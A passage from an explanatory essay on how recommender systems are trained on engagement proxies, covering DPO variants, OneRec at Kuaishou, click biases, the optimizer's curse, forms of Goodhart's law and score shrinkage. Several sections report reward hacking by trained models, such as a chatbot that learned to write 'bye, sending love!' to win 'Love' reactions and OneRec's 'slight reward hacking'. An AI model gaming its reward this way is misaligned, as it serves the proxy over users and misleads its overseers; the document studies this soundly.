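−log( exp(r_next) / [exp(r_next) + Σ exp(r_random)] )

where the sum runs over all the random titles. With only one random title, this is ordinary DPO. On MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, a model trained with three random negatives picked the logged next film from a list of candidates in 52.6% of tests, compared with 49.5% for a model trained with one. More negatives helped further on a music dataset, up to the fifteen that Chen and colleagues tried. In these tests the right answer is always the title that came next in the log. A model that picked a film the user would have enjoyed more would lose a point.

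Random negatives also have a side effect, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, work out exactly. If p is how often an item appears as the preferred answer in a given context, and q is how often it appears as the rejected one, then DPO's ideal solution gives the item a probability proportional to

π_ref · (p/q)^(1/β)

Drawing negatives evenly from the catalogue makes q the same for every item, so differences in boost depend only on how often items appear in the logs. With β = 0.5, an item that appears four times as often as another gets a boost 16 times as large. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a model to recommend from 100 items without any user history. Fine-tuning on the logged choices alone tilted its recommendations slightly towards the most popular of five groups of items. After DPO with random negatives, nearly all its recommendations came from that group.

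SPRec tries to reduce over-recommendation by using the model's own earlier recommendations as the rejected answers. Titles that the model recommends too often then appear more often as rejected answers, and training pushes them down. On MovieLens, the three most recommended films made up 15.1% of SPRec's recommendations and 24.5% of S-DPO's. SPRec also placed the logged film in its top five slightly more often (3.9% of tests against 3.1%). On Goodreads, a dataset about books, SPRec again spread its recommendations more widely, but it found the logged book less often than S-DPO did (3.3% against 4.2%).

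SPRec uses the model's previous recommendations as negatives, meaning it treats them as worse than what the user chose next. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by taking negatives from the current model at every training step, because an earlier copy makes different mistakes from the current one. It uses a form of reinforcement learning in which a title gets a reward of 1 if it matches the log and 0 if it doesn't, plus an adjustment that penalises non-matching titles more the higher the model ranked them. Researchers call this kind of reward "verifiable", but software can verify only whether a title matches the log, not whether the user would have disliked the others.

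### Letting a reward model choose both sides

A platform can't directly copy DPO, Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, because it normally shows only one list of videos per request and can't observe how the same person would have reacted to a different list at that moment. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by bringing back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

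OneRec is another Kuaishou system. It generates a whole list of five videos at once, instead of scoring candidates one by one. It first learns to imitate lists that did well, using criteria such as whether the user watched at least five of the videos, whether total watch time passed a threshold, and whether the user liked, saved or shared anything. The preference stage then works as follows:

1. Engineers train a reward model on logged behaviour to predict how a user will respond to a list, including time watched, follows and likes.
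2. For a random 1% of training examples, OneRec generates 128 different lists for the same user.
3. The reward model scores all 128. The list with the highest score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss trains the next version of OneRec on these pairs, with the current version as the reference, and the cycle repeats.

The user may not have seen either list in such a pair, so the preference depends entirely on the reward model's predictions. If the reward model scores a list of quarrels between neighbours higher than a list of shipwreck documentaries, the commuter is recorded as preferring the quarrels, whatever she thinks of either list.

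The construction works only if the reward model orders lists as the user would. Deng and colleagues' offline tests can't check this because they use the same reward model to score the lists. By that model's estimates, the preference stage raised the chance of a like for the best generated list from 6.6% to 12.0%. In a live test on 1% of the traffic, OneRec increased total watch time by 1.68% over the existing system, compared with 1.21% without the preference stage. But Deng and colleagues write that the online results also revealed limitations in interactions such as likes, which is hard to reconcile with the near doubling of the offline estimate.

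By mid-2025 a later version of OneRec, trained with reinforcement learning, handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that it is not well defined which objectives correspond to a "good" recommendation, and that the company has hundreds of competing goals.

### Errors that push in one direction

Random mistakes in the pairs, such as an accidental like, mostly average out over billions of examples, but the errors described below don't, because they bias many pairs in the same direction.

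**Exposure.** All four constructions have trouble with items the user never saw. How much harm this does depends on where the negatives come from. Suppose a platform has a million videos and one person would enjoy 2,000 of them. A random negative is then wrong only once in 500 draws, but most random negatives are useless for training, because even a half-trained model ranks tax law videos low for a fan of shipwrecks. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, which are items treated as rejected that the model rates highly. If the model is any good, many of these are videos the person would have enjoyed. If she would have enjoyed half of the model's top picks, half of the hard negatives are false.

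S-DPO automatically concentrates on hard negatives, because each negative's share of the downward push is proportional to exp(r). If three negatives have r values of 2, 0 and 0, the top-rated one receives 79% of the push. A film the user would have loved but has never come across is likely to be the top-rated one. Hard negatives can still be worth the risk. When Gao and colleagues replaced some of SPRec's self-generated negatives with random ones on MovieLens, both variety and accuracy got worse. However, their accuracy measure has the same flaw as the training pairs, because it counts every title except the logged one as a mistake.

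People look at the top of a page first and often never reach the bottom, so an item's position affects its clicks. Gao and colleagues mention this position bias among the well-studied faults of recommender data. For example, suppose two articles are equally appealing, and 10% of readers would click either one if they noticed it. If 90% of readers notice the article in first place and 45% notice the one in fifth, the click rates are 9% and 4.5%. Among readers who click only one of the two, about twice as many click the top one. Any rule that ranks clicked items above unclicked ones will then produce a two-to-one preference for the top article, even though readers have no preference. An earlier version of the ranking chose the positions, so these clicks partly reinforce its choices in the next round of training.

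Ranking videos by seconds watched favours long ones. Someone who quits a ten-minute documentary after one minute has still watched for twice as long as someone who plays a 30-second clip once to the end. Using the share of each video watched favours short videos instead, because 30 seconds is easier to finish than ten minutes. Counting actions doesn't avoid the problem, because users can't react to other videos while they are watching one.

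Kuaishou's engineers observed this last effect. In offline tests, their models got better at ranking by both watch time and interactions, but in live use watch time rose and interactions fell. To explain this, He and colleagues describe a user who has 20 seconds to spend. One video would take all 20 seconds and has a 0.8 chance of getting an interaction. Two others would take 10 and 5 seconds, with chances of 0.7 and 0.4. Ranking by probability puts the long video first and yields 0.8 expected interactions. Showing the two shorter videos first yields 1.1 in 15 seconds.

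So EMER divides each predicted chance of an interaction by the predicted watch time. A version without this step lowered shares by 10.8% and comments by 6.7% compared with the old formula, whereas full EMER raised both slightly. The correction makes interactions more frequent, but it also favours videos with shorter predicted watch times. Suppose the commuter has a 6% chance of liking a documentary she would watch for 240 seconds, and a 3% chance of liking a clip she would watch for 30 seconds. She is twice as likely to like the documentary, but the clip has four times as many expected likes per second, so it is ranked first in the pair.

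People differ in how they show that they enjoyed something. He et al. illustrate this with two heat maps of behaviour on Kuaishou, one by how active users are and one by genre. New users follow accounts more readily than the most active users do (0.33 against 0.14 on the map's normalised scale). People tend to watch film, television and entertainment videos for longer, but they are more inclined to like, follow and save when watching music videos.

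EMER compares videos only within a single request from a single user, so it never compares the responses of someone who likes everything with those of someone who likes nothing. But under the action-counting rule, a user who never presses a button can produce pairs only through watch time, so the training signal from likes, follows and shares all comes from more demonstrative users. Differences between genres also remain, even within one person's feed. If a user watches a long film clip without pressing anything, then likes and saves a song, the song wins by two actions to none, or two to one if the long viewing counts, even if the user preferred the film clip.

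He and colleagues read the heat maps as evidence that equally satisfied people behave differently. But the maps show only behaviour, so they also fit other explanations. New users may follow more accounts because long-standing users already follow the creators they like, or because new users are enjoying themselves more. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure of satisfaction that doesn't come from behaviour.

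## Why sorting by a score favours its errors

If a platform removed every bias of this kind, and its remaining errors were random and overrated items as often as they underrated them, the item at the top of the feed would still be overrated on average. Sorting by the score is enough to cause this, even if nobody games the score and the model isn't trained further.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example from advertising. Two ads each have a true click rate of 50%. A model independently estimates each rate as either 60% or 40%, with equal chances, so it is right on average. The system shows the ad with the higher estimate. At least one ad gets the 60% estimate three times out of four, so the average estimate for the winning ad is 0.75 · 60% + 0.25 · 40% = 55%, although people still click it only 50% of the time.

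### Why the winner disappoints

Write each item's score as

score = utility + error

Utility here is how satisfied the user would be with the item, expressed as a number. The error covers everything else, including badly predicted clicks and clicks that don't reflect satisfaction. Assume that the error averages zero for every item, and compare the item that wins with the item that is truly best:

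1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best item's score, or it wouldn't have won.
2. The best item's score equals its utility on average, because its errors average zero.
3. The best item's utility is at least as high as the winner's.

So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its utility, and strictly higher unless the best item always wins. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on whether the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and pointed out that people who compare results with estimates will be disappointed even though the estimates are unbiased.

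With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the errors. With thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it is too high by about two. This excess shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

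A feed's final ranking is probably closer to the first case than the last, because earlier stages have already removed the items that scored badly. But if three videos are equally good, the user loses nothing when the most overrated one is ranked first, even if it disappoints.

The excess does cause trouble in evaluation, because a team that estimates the value of a new ranking with the same scores that produced it will overestimate that value. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that, in an extreme case, such evaluations of refugee matching can show gains of about 60% when the true effect is zero.

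Fan and colleagues measured the effect in ad recommendation. They trained Meta's open-source recommendation model on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, then looked at the 2% of test ads with the highest predictions. The model overestimated clicks on these by 3.23%. Part of this excess arose because the researchers had removed some of the clicked ads from the test set, to imitate a live system that chooses from a wider pool than it was trained on. After standard corrections to the predictions, an excess of 1.6% to 2.3% remained, which the researchers attribute largely to selection.

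A 3% error in predicting clicks is small, but it doesn't measure how well clicks reflect satisfaction.

### A case where sorting harder still helps

Suppose the candidates' utility and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The score then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and its correlation with utility is 3/5, or 0.6.

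Utility accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so an item that scores 10 points above average has an expected utility only 3.6 points above average. The other 6.4 points are, on average, error. If each quantity is measured in its own standard deviations, the rule becomes

expected utility = 0.6 · score

The expected score of the top item depends on how many candidates there are:

| Candidates | Expected score of the top item | Its expected utility |
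|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 |

The shortfall grows from 0.62 with 10 candidates to 1.30 with 1,000, so anyone who expected utility to match the score would be more disappointed by the best of 1,000 than by the best of 10. But expected utility also doubles, so the user is better off with the larger pool. This is the mildest form of the regressional type of Goodhart's law, in which the score overstates utility but sorting by it does no harm. If all the items' scores are equally reliable, no other ordering would do better.

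The middle column also shows the utility users would get if the platform could sort by utility directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's answers, proves that no selection method can beat this maximum, and that for N candidates it never exceeds √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with N. When the score's correlation with utility is 0.6, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises expected utility from 1.94 to 2.92. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would achieve the same with only a thousand candidates.

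### When sorting harder does harm

When score and utility are jointly normal, expected utility is a linear function of the score. If the two are positively correlated, a higher score always means higher expected utility. Among the very top items, the correlation fades towards zero because their scores hardly differ, but their expected utility keeps rising as the cut-off goes up. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign". Sorting by a positively correlated score can do harm only if score and utility are not jointly normal.

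Huge errors may be more common than they would be under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this case, assuming for most of their results that the error is independent of utility. They keep only the items whose score exceeds a cut-off, then examine how the utility of the remaining items changes as the cut-off rises.

Suppose utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an item has a score above 50. Nearly all of that score must be error. An item with a utility of 0 needs an error above 50 to score that high, while an item with a utility of 1 needs an error above 49. The score is therefore informative about utility only if errors above 49 are much more common than errors above 50, which depends on the distribution of the errors.

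| Errors | Errors above 49 for each one above 50 | Expected utility as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | More than 10²¹ | Rises towards 1 |
| Exponential, average 0.25 | 55 | Levels off at 0.77 |
| Power law, exponent 2.5 | 1.05 | Rises, then falls back towards 0.5 |

With exponential errors, each additional point of error is rarer by the same factor (here 55), so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further information about an item's utility. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a constant, here about 5.7. Very large errors are so common that a perfect item is only 5% more likely than a worthless one to score above 50. The highest-scoring items are little better than a random draw, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

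The decline can begin well before scores of 50. If the smallest power-law error is 0.1, the top 10% of items by score have an average utility of 0.90, the top 1% average 0.76, and the top 0.1% average 0.63. A feed that picked at random from the top 10% would serve its users better than one that showed them the highest-scoring items. This is the strong form of the law, and it occurs even though the correlation between score and utility across all items is 0.89, higher than the 0.6 of the normal example.

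So a high correlation across all items doesn't show that sorting is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. When ρ is 0.9, that share is about half. The formula is a rough guide at best. In the example above, it gives 52%, but the best cut-off is at about 10%.

Heavy tails can also help the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if utility and error both follow power laws and utility has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and utility among the top items approaches 1. An item with an extremely high score then almost certainly has extremely high utility.

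The assumption that errors are independent of utility is doubtful for feeds. Posts that make people angry may attract unusually many comments, in which case some of the worst items have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when bad items have heavier-tailed errors, expected utility can fall without limit as the cut-off rises. This can happen even if errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of utility.

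Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to go with low utility and selection drives utility down to its minimum. Utility falls faster there when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. A platform would therefore need to know which items have large errors, as well as how often such errors occur.

The theorems describe what happens as the cut-off goes to infinity, but real scores are bounded. A predicted probability never exceeds 1, so a formula like X's has a highest possible value. The effect on a feed depends on how the errors are distributed over the range of scores that its ranking reaches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between algorithms and users produces heavy tails, and illustrate the danger with a simulated user, but neither is evidence about any actual feed. Checking would require satisfaction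 data on the highest-scoring items, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

### When the relation bends

Sorting can also do harm without any random error. Suppose readers enjoy lively headlines up to a point, and a headline with a liveliness score of s standard deviations above average has a utility of

s − s²/4

Utility rises with the score until s = 2, then falls. Across all headlines, the score's correlation with utility is 0.94, so it would look like a good proxy to a team that checked it on a random sample. The top-scoring headline has an expected utility of 0.86 with 10 candidates and 0.89 with 100. This drops to 0.58 with 1,000 candidates and about −1.1 with a million, well below the −0.25 expected from a headline picked at random.

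This is the extremal type of Goodhart's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal types to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal type is harder to anticipate. In the headline example, only 2.3% of items lie beyond the turning point, so a random sample of 200 would contain four or five of them, whereas the top item in a sorted list of 1,000 candidates would nearly always lie beyond it.

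Having more candidates makes this problem worse. So does a more accurate model of liveliness, because it identifies the extreme headlines more reliably. Fixing the problem requires learning the point at which more liveliness starts to lower satisfaction, which again requires measuring satisfaction among items with very high scores.

### Shrinking uncertain scores

For random errors there is a standard remedy, which Smith and Winkler recommend. It is to treat each score as evidence about utility and pull it towards the average:

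adjusted score = average + B · (score − average)

B is the variance of utility divided by the sum of the variances of utility and error. In the normal example, with standard deviations of 3 for utility and 4 for error, B is 9/25, or 0.36. An item that scores 10 points above average is adjusted to 3.6 points above average, which is its expected utility, so the adjusted scores do not overstate utility on average.

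But if B is the same for every item, shrinking leaves the order unchanged, so the user sees the same feed. Fan and colleagues' method works this way by design. They train the model twice, measure how much the two sets of predictions differ, and pull every prediction towards the average by a single factor. In the Criteo test, this changed the error for the top 2% of ads from 3.23% to −0.44% without changing the ranking. Advertisers benefit because the estimates determine what they pay, but the people who see the ads get no better selection.

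Shrinking scores toward the average changes their order only when some scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose one video scores 10 points above average with an error of 4 points, and another scores 5 points above average with an error of 1 point. The shrinkage factor B is 0.36 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the second video moves ahead, with an adjusted score 4.5 points above average compared with 3.6 for the first.

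*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) describes a common case. Some items have been shown once and clicked once, so their click rate is 100%, while others have been shown a thousand times and have a click rate of 50%. Sorting by the raw rate puts the items with a single view first, and a large catalogue will always contain some of these. If the platform starts from a typical click rate of 10% and gives it the same weight as 50 views, the estimates become 12% for an item shown once and 48% for one shown a thousand times.

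Some researchers go further and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so that an item ranks by a cautious estimate of its value. If an uncertain item looks worse than average, shrinking moves its estimate up towards the average, whereas a penalty moves it further down. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, found in simulations that this pessimism led to significantly better recommendations, especially when there were many items to choose from and little training data. The method depends on the platform having shown good items often enough to be sure of their value. If the old ranking never showed a good item, its value remains uncertain and the penalty keeps it hidden.

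The same correction helps whenever a company picks winners from a set of noisy estimates. A team that tests twenty settings of its value formula and launches the one with the best result should expect a smaller gain after launch than in the test. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version of shrinkage reduced this kind of bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

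These methods can do little about the gap between engagement and satisfaction. A platform can estimate its uncertainty about clicks by counting views or by training a model twice. For a video with ten million views, that uncertainty is close to zero, so the video's score barely shrinks, even though its completion rate may be a poor guide to whether people were glad they watched. To calculate the right B for satisfaction, the platform would need to know how far satisfaction typically departs from the score for each kind of item.

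### Adding risky items to the list

Pessimism also has a drawback, because an unfamiliar item may be one that a few people would love. Besbes and colleagues model a user who picks one of two recommended items or does something else, and they show how a platform can try unfamiliar items with little loss.

Each item has a value v for a given user, and doing something else has a value of 0. On every visit, random amounts are added to all three values to represent passing moods, and the user takes the highest total. With the usual choice of distribution for these amounts, the formulas are

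chance of engaging = (e^v₁ + e^v₂) / (1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

average utility = ln(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

Two popular items, each with a value of 1, give an engagement rate of 84.5% and an average utility of 1.86. Engagement has a ceiling that popular items nearly reach, so rare items of enormous value can't rise to the top here as they do in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's favourable case.

In the model, a niche item has a value of (1 − p)/p for its fans, who make up a share p of users, and −1 for everyone else, so its average value across all users is zero. When it replaces a popular item, the engagement rate of users who aren't fans falls from 84.5% to 75.5%, and their average utility falls from 1.86 to 1.41.

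The utility-aware policy that Besbes and colleagues propose starts by showing each new user one popular item and one niche item. If the user chooses the niche item, the platform keeps recommending it. Otherwise, it switches to two popular items. Fans of the niche item nearly always choose it. Other users choose it on a whim only 9% of the time, so the platform stops showing it to most of them after one visit.

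This explains how the policy could raise utility by 53% while lowering engagement by 0.12% when the next visit counts for 99% as much as the current one. Almost everyone has one slightly worse visit, which matters little over a long series of visits. The fans gain (1 − p)/p on nearly every visit. Since they are a share p of users, this adds 1 − p, or close to 1, to an average utility of 1.86.

Under the same formulas and the same weight on the next visit, the trial gains more engagement than it loses if more than about one user in 160 is a fan. If the next visit counted for 99.9% as much as the current one, one fan in about 1,600 users would be enough. When fans are rarer than the threshold, a platform that maximises engagement would show only popular items and forgo the entire gain in utility.

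Near-optimal engagement and near-optimal utility are compatible here on the assumption that the list has room for both a popular item and a niche one, and that users return many times, regardless of how the last visit went. If the platform could show only one item, replacing the popular item with the niche one would cut a non-fan's engagement rate from 73% to 27%, so the trial would lose about five times as much engagement. If the next visit counted for only 90% as much as the current one, the loss of engagement would be about 1.2%, ten times as large. A real user might also delete the app after a bad first session.

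The platform must also be able to recognise fans from their choices. In the model, a fan's preference never changes and is so strong that one choice is almost enough to identify them. Real users may click on an unfamiliar item out of curiosity or because its title is misleading.

The gain in utility depends mostly on how much fans are assumed to value niche items. If one user in 160 is a fan, the formula gives the niche item a value of 159 for that person, compared with 1 for a popular item. If the value were 5, the same policy would raise average utility by less than 1%. Engagement would be nearly the same in both cases, because a fan would choose the item on about 98% of visits at a value of 5 and on practically all visits at 159.

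## Training too hard on a constructed reward

Some recommenders generate their own suggestions, and engineers can train them to produce suggestions that score higher. Unlike sorting, which leaves the candidates and their scores unchanged, this training changes the candidates, because each round makes the model suggest more of whatever scored well in the round before. The proxy here is a reward, a number that a rule or another model gives to each suggestion.

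Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how over-optimisation usually unfolds: the reward goes up while the target stalls or falls. Early in training, outputs with higher rewards are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to construct the reward, where the reward is a poor guide to quality.

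Overfitting can look similar but has a different cause. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training examples, so it scores worse on new examples by the same measure it was trained on. Engineers catch this by testing the model on data held back from training. Suppose training raises a recommender's average reward from 0.60 to 0.75 for the users in its training data and to 0.74 for everyone else, while users' own ratings fall from 3.8 stars to 3.5. The model has barely overfitted, so the held-back data wouldn't reveal the problem, and more data labelled by the same reward wouldn't help.

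Over-optimising a model against a score can also do more damage than sorting by that score. If one candidate in a thousand has a wildly inflated score, a feed that sorts 100 random candidates will include such an item on about one request in ten, but a model trained on those scores may learn to produce one on every request.

### How training finds a reward's mistakes

Training on a reward model's scores can amplify its errors even if nobody designs the training to search for them. The recommender generates several suggestions for a user, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the reward model overrates a suggestion, training reinforces it as much as one that deserves the same score. The overrated suggestion then appears more often in the next round and is reinforced again.

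A model that generates lists can also produce lists very different from any that users have seen. The first OneRec generated lists of five videos. Even a catalogue of a million videos allows about 10³⁰ such lists, so nearly every list the model could produce is new, and the reward model has to extrapolate. In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness of using a ranking model as the reward, which their employer, the Chinese online retailer JD.com, had done in an earlier system.

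Xu, Yao and Zou (2026), another team at JD.com, divided their training examples into groups to see where such a reward helps in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. The reward helped most when the generator was uncertain and the ranking model could distinguish the logged item from the generator's other suggestions. On the remaining examples it made little difference or did harm, so they propose applying it selectively.

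Models that write text for or about users show the same behaviour more visibly. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned to write summaries of users for a recommender. When the reward was the probability of the right answer given the summary, the summaries focused on the user's activities and left out most of the other material, because a few decisive facts raise that probability the most. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions began writing "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

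### Four rewards for one recommender

Tan and colleagues, at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore, compared four rewards on the same task. Their system, ReRe, trains a small language model to write the title of a customer's next item, given up to ten earlier items. Software blocks any word that wouldn't continue a title in the catalogue, so every answer is a real item.

The comparison of rewards uses two Amazon datasets. "Industrial and Scientific" has 3,685 items and about 36,000 training examples, and "Toys and Games" has 11,251 items and about 113,000. The researchers dropped customers and items with fewer than five interactions, trained on the earliest 80% of the data and tested on the latest 10%.

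The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes 16 different titles for one customer.
2. Each title gets a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each title's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the title's advantage.
4. Training makes titles with positive advantages more probable and the others less so, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model.

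Suppose the reward is 1 for the title in the log and 0 for anything else. If one of the 16 titles matches, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The match gets an advantage of 3.9 and the other 15 each get −0.26. If none matches, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that customer.

This exact match is one of the four rewards. The ranking reward adds a penalty for wrong titles, which is larger for titles the model gave a higher probability. When all 16 titles are wrong, the most likely one loses 0.16 and the least likely loses 0.04, so the model can still learn from a group without a match. The semantic reward uses OpenAI text embeddings to measure how similar a title is in meaning to the logged one. The collaborative reward is the item's score from SASRec, a conventional recommender that learns from sequences of past interactions.

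The results below use NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten places.

| Reward | NDCG@10, Industrial | Logged item in top ten, Industrial | NDCG@10, Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.1256 | 17.1% | 0.0762 |
| Exact match | 0.1220 | 17.1% | 0.0733 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0394 | 5.9% | 0.0307 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0414 | 8.9% | 0.0197 |

During training, the semantic and SASRec rewards kept rising while NDCG@10 fell. This is over-optimisation if one accepts the next logged item as the target. The ranking reward beat exact match by only about 3% on Industrial and 4% on Toys, but both did more than twice as well as the semantic and SASRec rewards on each dataset.

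Rewarding similarity to the logged title can lower accuracy, even though no title is more similar to it than itself, because the model can't predict the next item with certainty. Suppose a customer has a 40% chance of buying drill bits next, a 30% chance of buying gloves and a 30% chance of buying masking tape. If only an exact match is rewarded, drill bits are the best suggestion. But suppose the reward is similarity, the three products have a similarity of 0.2 to one another, and a workshop starter kit has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The expected reward is then 0.52 for drill bits and 0.6 for the kit, so training favours the kit, which the customer isn't going to buy. This is one way for similarity to rise as accuracy falls, though Tan and colleagues don't establish that it is what happened.

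The SASRec result is harder to explain. Used directly as a recommender, SASRec reached an NDCG@10 of 0.0806 on Industrial and 0.0374 on Toys, but the model trained on its scores reached only about half that on each dataset. Errors in SASRec's ranking can't be the only cause of the gap, because a model that copied the ranking exactly would have done as well as SASRec. Training may have concentrated probability on a few high-scoring items and left the rest of the top ten poorly ordered.

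Tan and colleagues also looked at S-DPO, the version of DPO that uses random titles as negatives. It has no separate reward, but its loss depends on a margin, which measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the logged title than that of the random ones. On Industrial, this margin also rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

This can happen because the margin depends only on a difference. Suppose the logged title's probability halves, from 2% to 1%, while a random title's falls a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, the margin rises from 0 to 0.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The probability removed from these two titles has to go to others, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

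On Toys, the S-DPO margin tracked accuracy more closely, but Tan and colleagues say NDCG changed too little to confirm that the two aligned. That doubt applies only to S-DPO; the semantic and SASRec rewards diverged from accuracy on Toys as well.

### Concentration on popular items

Under Gao and colleagues' formula, DPO with random negatives favours items that are common in the logs, so some of the probability can move to them. With β = 0.1, an item that appears twice as often as another gets a boost 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as large. As β approaches zero, the optimum of the training objective is to recommend only the most popular items.

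The formula describes the result training would produce if it reached the ideal solution. The test without user histories came close to that result, but the effect was much milder in tests with histories. The table gives the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items.

| Dataset | Imitating logged choices only | S-DPO | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 25.6% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
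| Goodreads (books) | 31.7% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| CDs and vinyl | 26.0% | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 35.1% | 25.6% |

S-DPO increased concentration by one percentage point on Goodreads and reduced it on the other three datasets, so these results don't show that DPO worsens popularity bias in ordinary use. Models that only imitated logged choices were already heavily concentrated, and S-DPO did little to reduce this. However, each model trained on only 4,096 examples per dataset, and longer training might bring the results closer to the formula.

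SPRec alternates between training the model to imitate logged choices and training it with its own recommendations as negatives. It stops pushing down an over-recommended item once the model recommends that item as often as it appears in the logs. The method therefore pulls the model back towards each item's popularity in the logs, including any popularity that came from an earlier recommender.

The imitation step helps keep the recommendations accurate. When the researchers removed it on MovieLens, the top three films' share fell further, to 8.4%, but the logged film reached the top five in only 1.8% of tests, compared with 3.9% for full SPRec. Variety is easy to increase if accuracy is allowed to fall, so a team that optimised variety alone would have the same problem with a new proxy.

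### The reward in OneRec

*OneRec Technical Report* describes the reward Kuaishou used to train its live recommender. The reward combines a preference score (the P-Score), a reward for valid output, and adjustments for the company's other needs.

The P-Score comes from a neural network that takes in information about a user and a video and produces a single number, p. Its loss is

−Σ w_k · [y_k · log p + (1 − y_k) · log(1 − p)]

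where y_k is 1 if the user showed behaviour k (a long view, say, or a like) and 0 otherwise, and w_k is that behaviour's weight. Engineers adjust the weights until p predicts every behaviour better. The report presents this as an advance on the old value formula, because the network can tailor the score to each user. But the p that minimises the loss on average is

p = Σ w_k · P(k) / Σ w_k

which is a weighted average of the probabilities of the behaviours. If a user has a 50% chance of a long view, a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, equal weights give 0.20. The probabilities vary from user to user, but the formula has one set of weights for everyone. An ideally trained P-Score is therefore another value formula, and it has the same gap between engagement and satisfaction.

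For each user in a 1% subset, OneRec generates 512 videos, gets a reward for each video and computes advantages as in GRPO. To find good settings, the engineers first used a simpler reward, the predicted probability that the user would view the video. One test compared training on samples from the model as it was before this stage with training on samples from the current model. The last three columns of the table show changes from Kuaishou's older system.

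| Source of samples | Average reward | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% | −13.51% |
| Current model | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |

Sampling from the current model raised the reward by 5.6% but barely changed time in the app. The report attributes this to a poorly defined reward "leading to slight reward hacking". That may be right, though a rise in a predicted probability needn't produce an equal percentage rise in minutes. Time in the app did not fall, but the last column is more worrying because people viewed about 14% fewer videos, and for longer. The engineers warn that longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean good recommendations.

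Choosing from more samples to find higher rewards also stopped increasing time spent in the app. When the model chose from 512 samples per user instead of 128, the reward rose from 0.2303 to 0.2350 and the gain in time spent in the app rose from 1.49% to 1.82%. With 2,048 samples, the reward was 0.2352 and the gain was 1.78%.

Using the P-Score as the reward raised time in the main app by 0.26%, watch time by 0.21% and videos viewed by 0.17%, compared with OneRec without it. The report treats these gains as a better experience for users. They do show that a broader reward avoids trading one of these measures for another, but all three measure engagement.

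Reinforcement learning had two side effects in OneRec that each required an additional reward. OneRec writes each video as three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. That makes about 550 billion combinations, most of which match no video. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to produce mostly valid combinations. Afterwards, more than half of its output was invalid, because making low-scoring videos less likely had also lowered the probabilities of many valid codes.

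The engineers responded by rewarding valid output. At first they checked the five of 128 combinations that the model rated most probable. Those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five at random instead, overall validity rose to 95% and stayed high. This is over-optimisation on a very small scale. The engineers could see it because software can check whether a code matches a video, but they have no such check for whether somebody was glad to have watched it.

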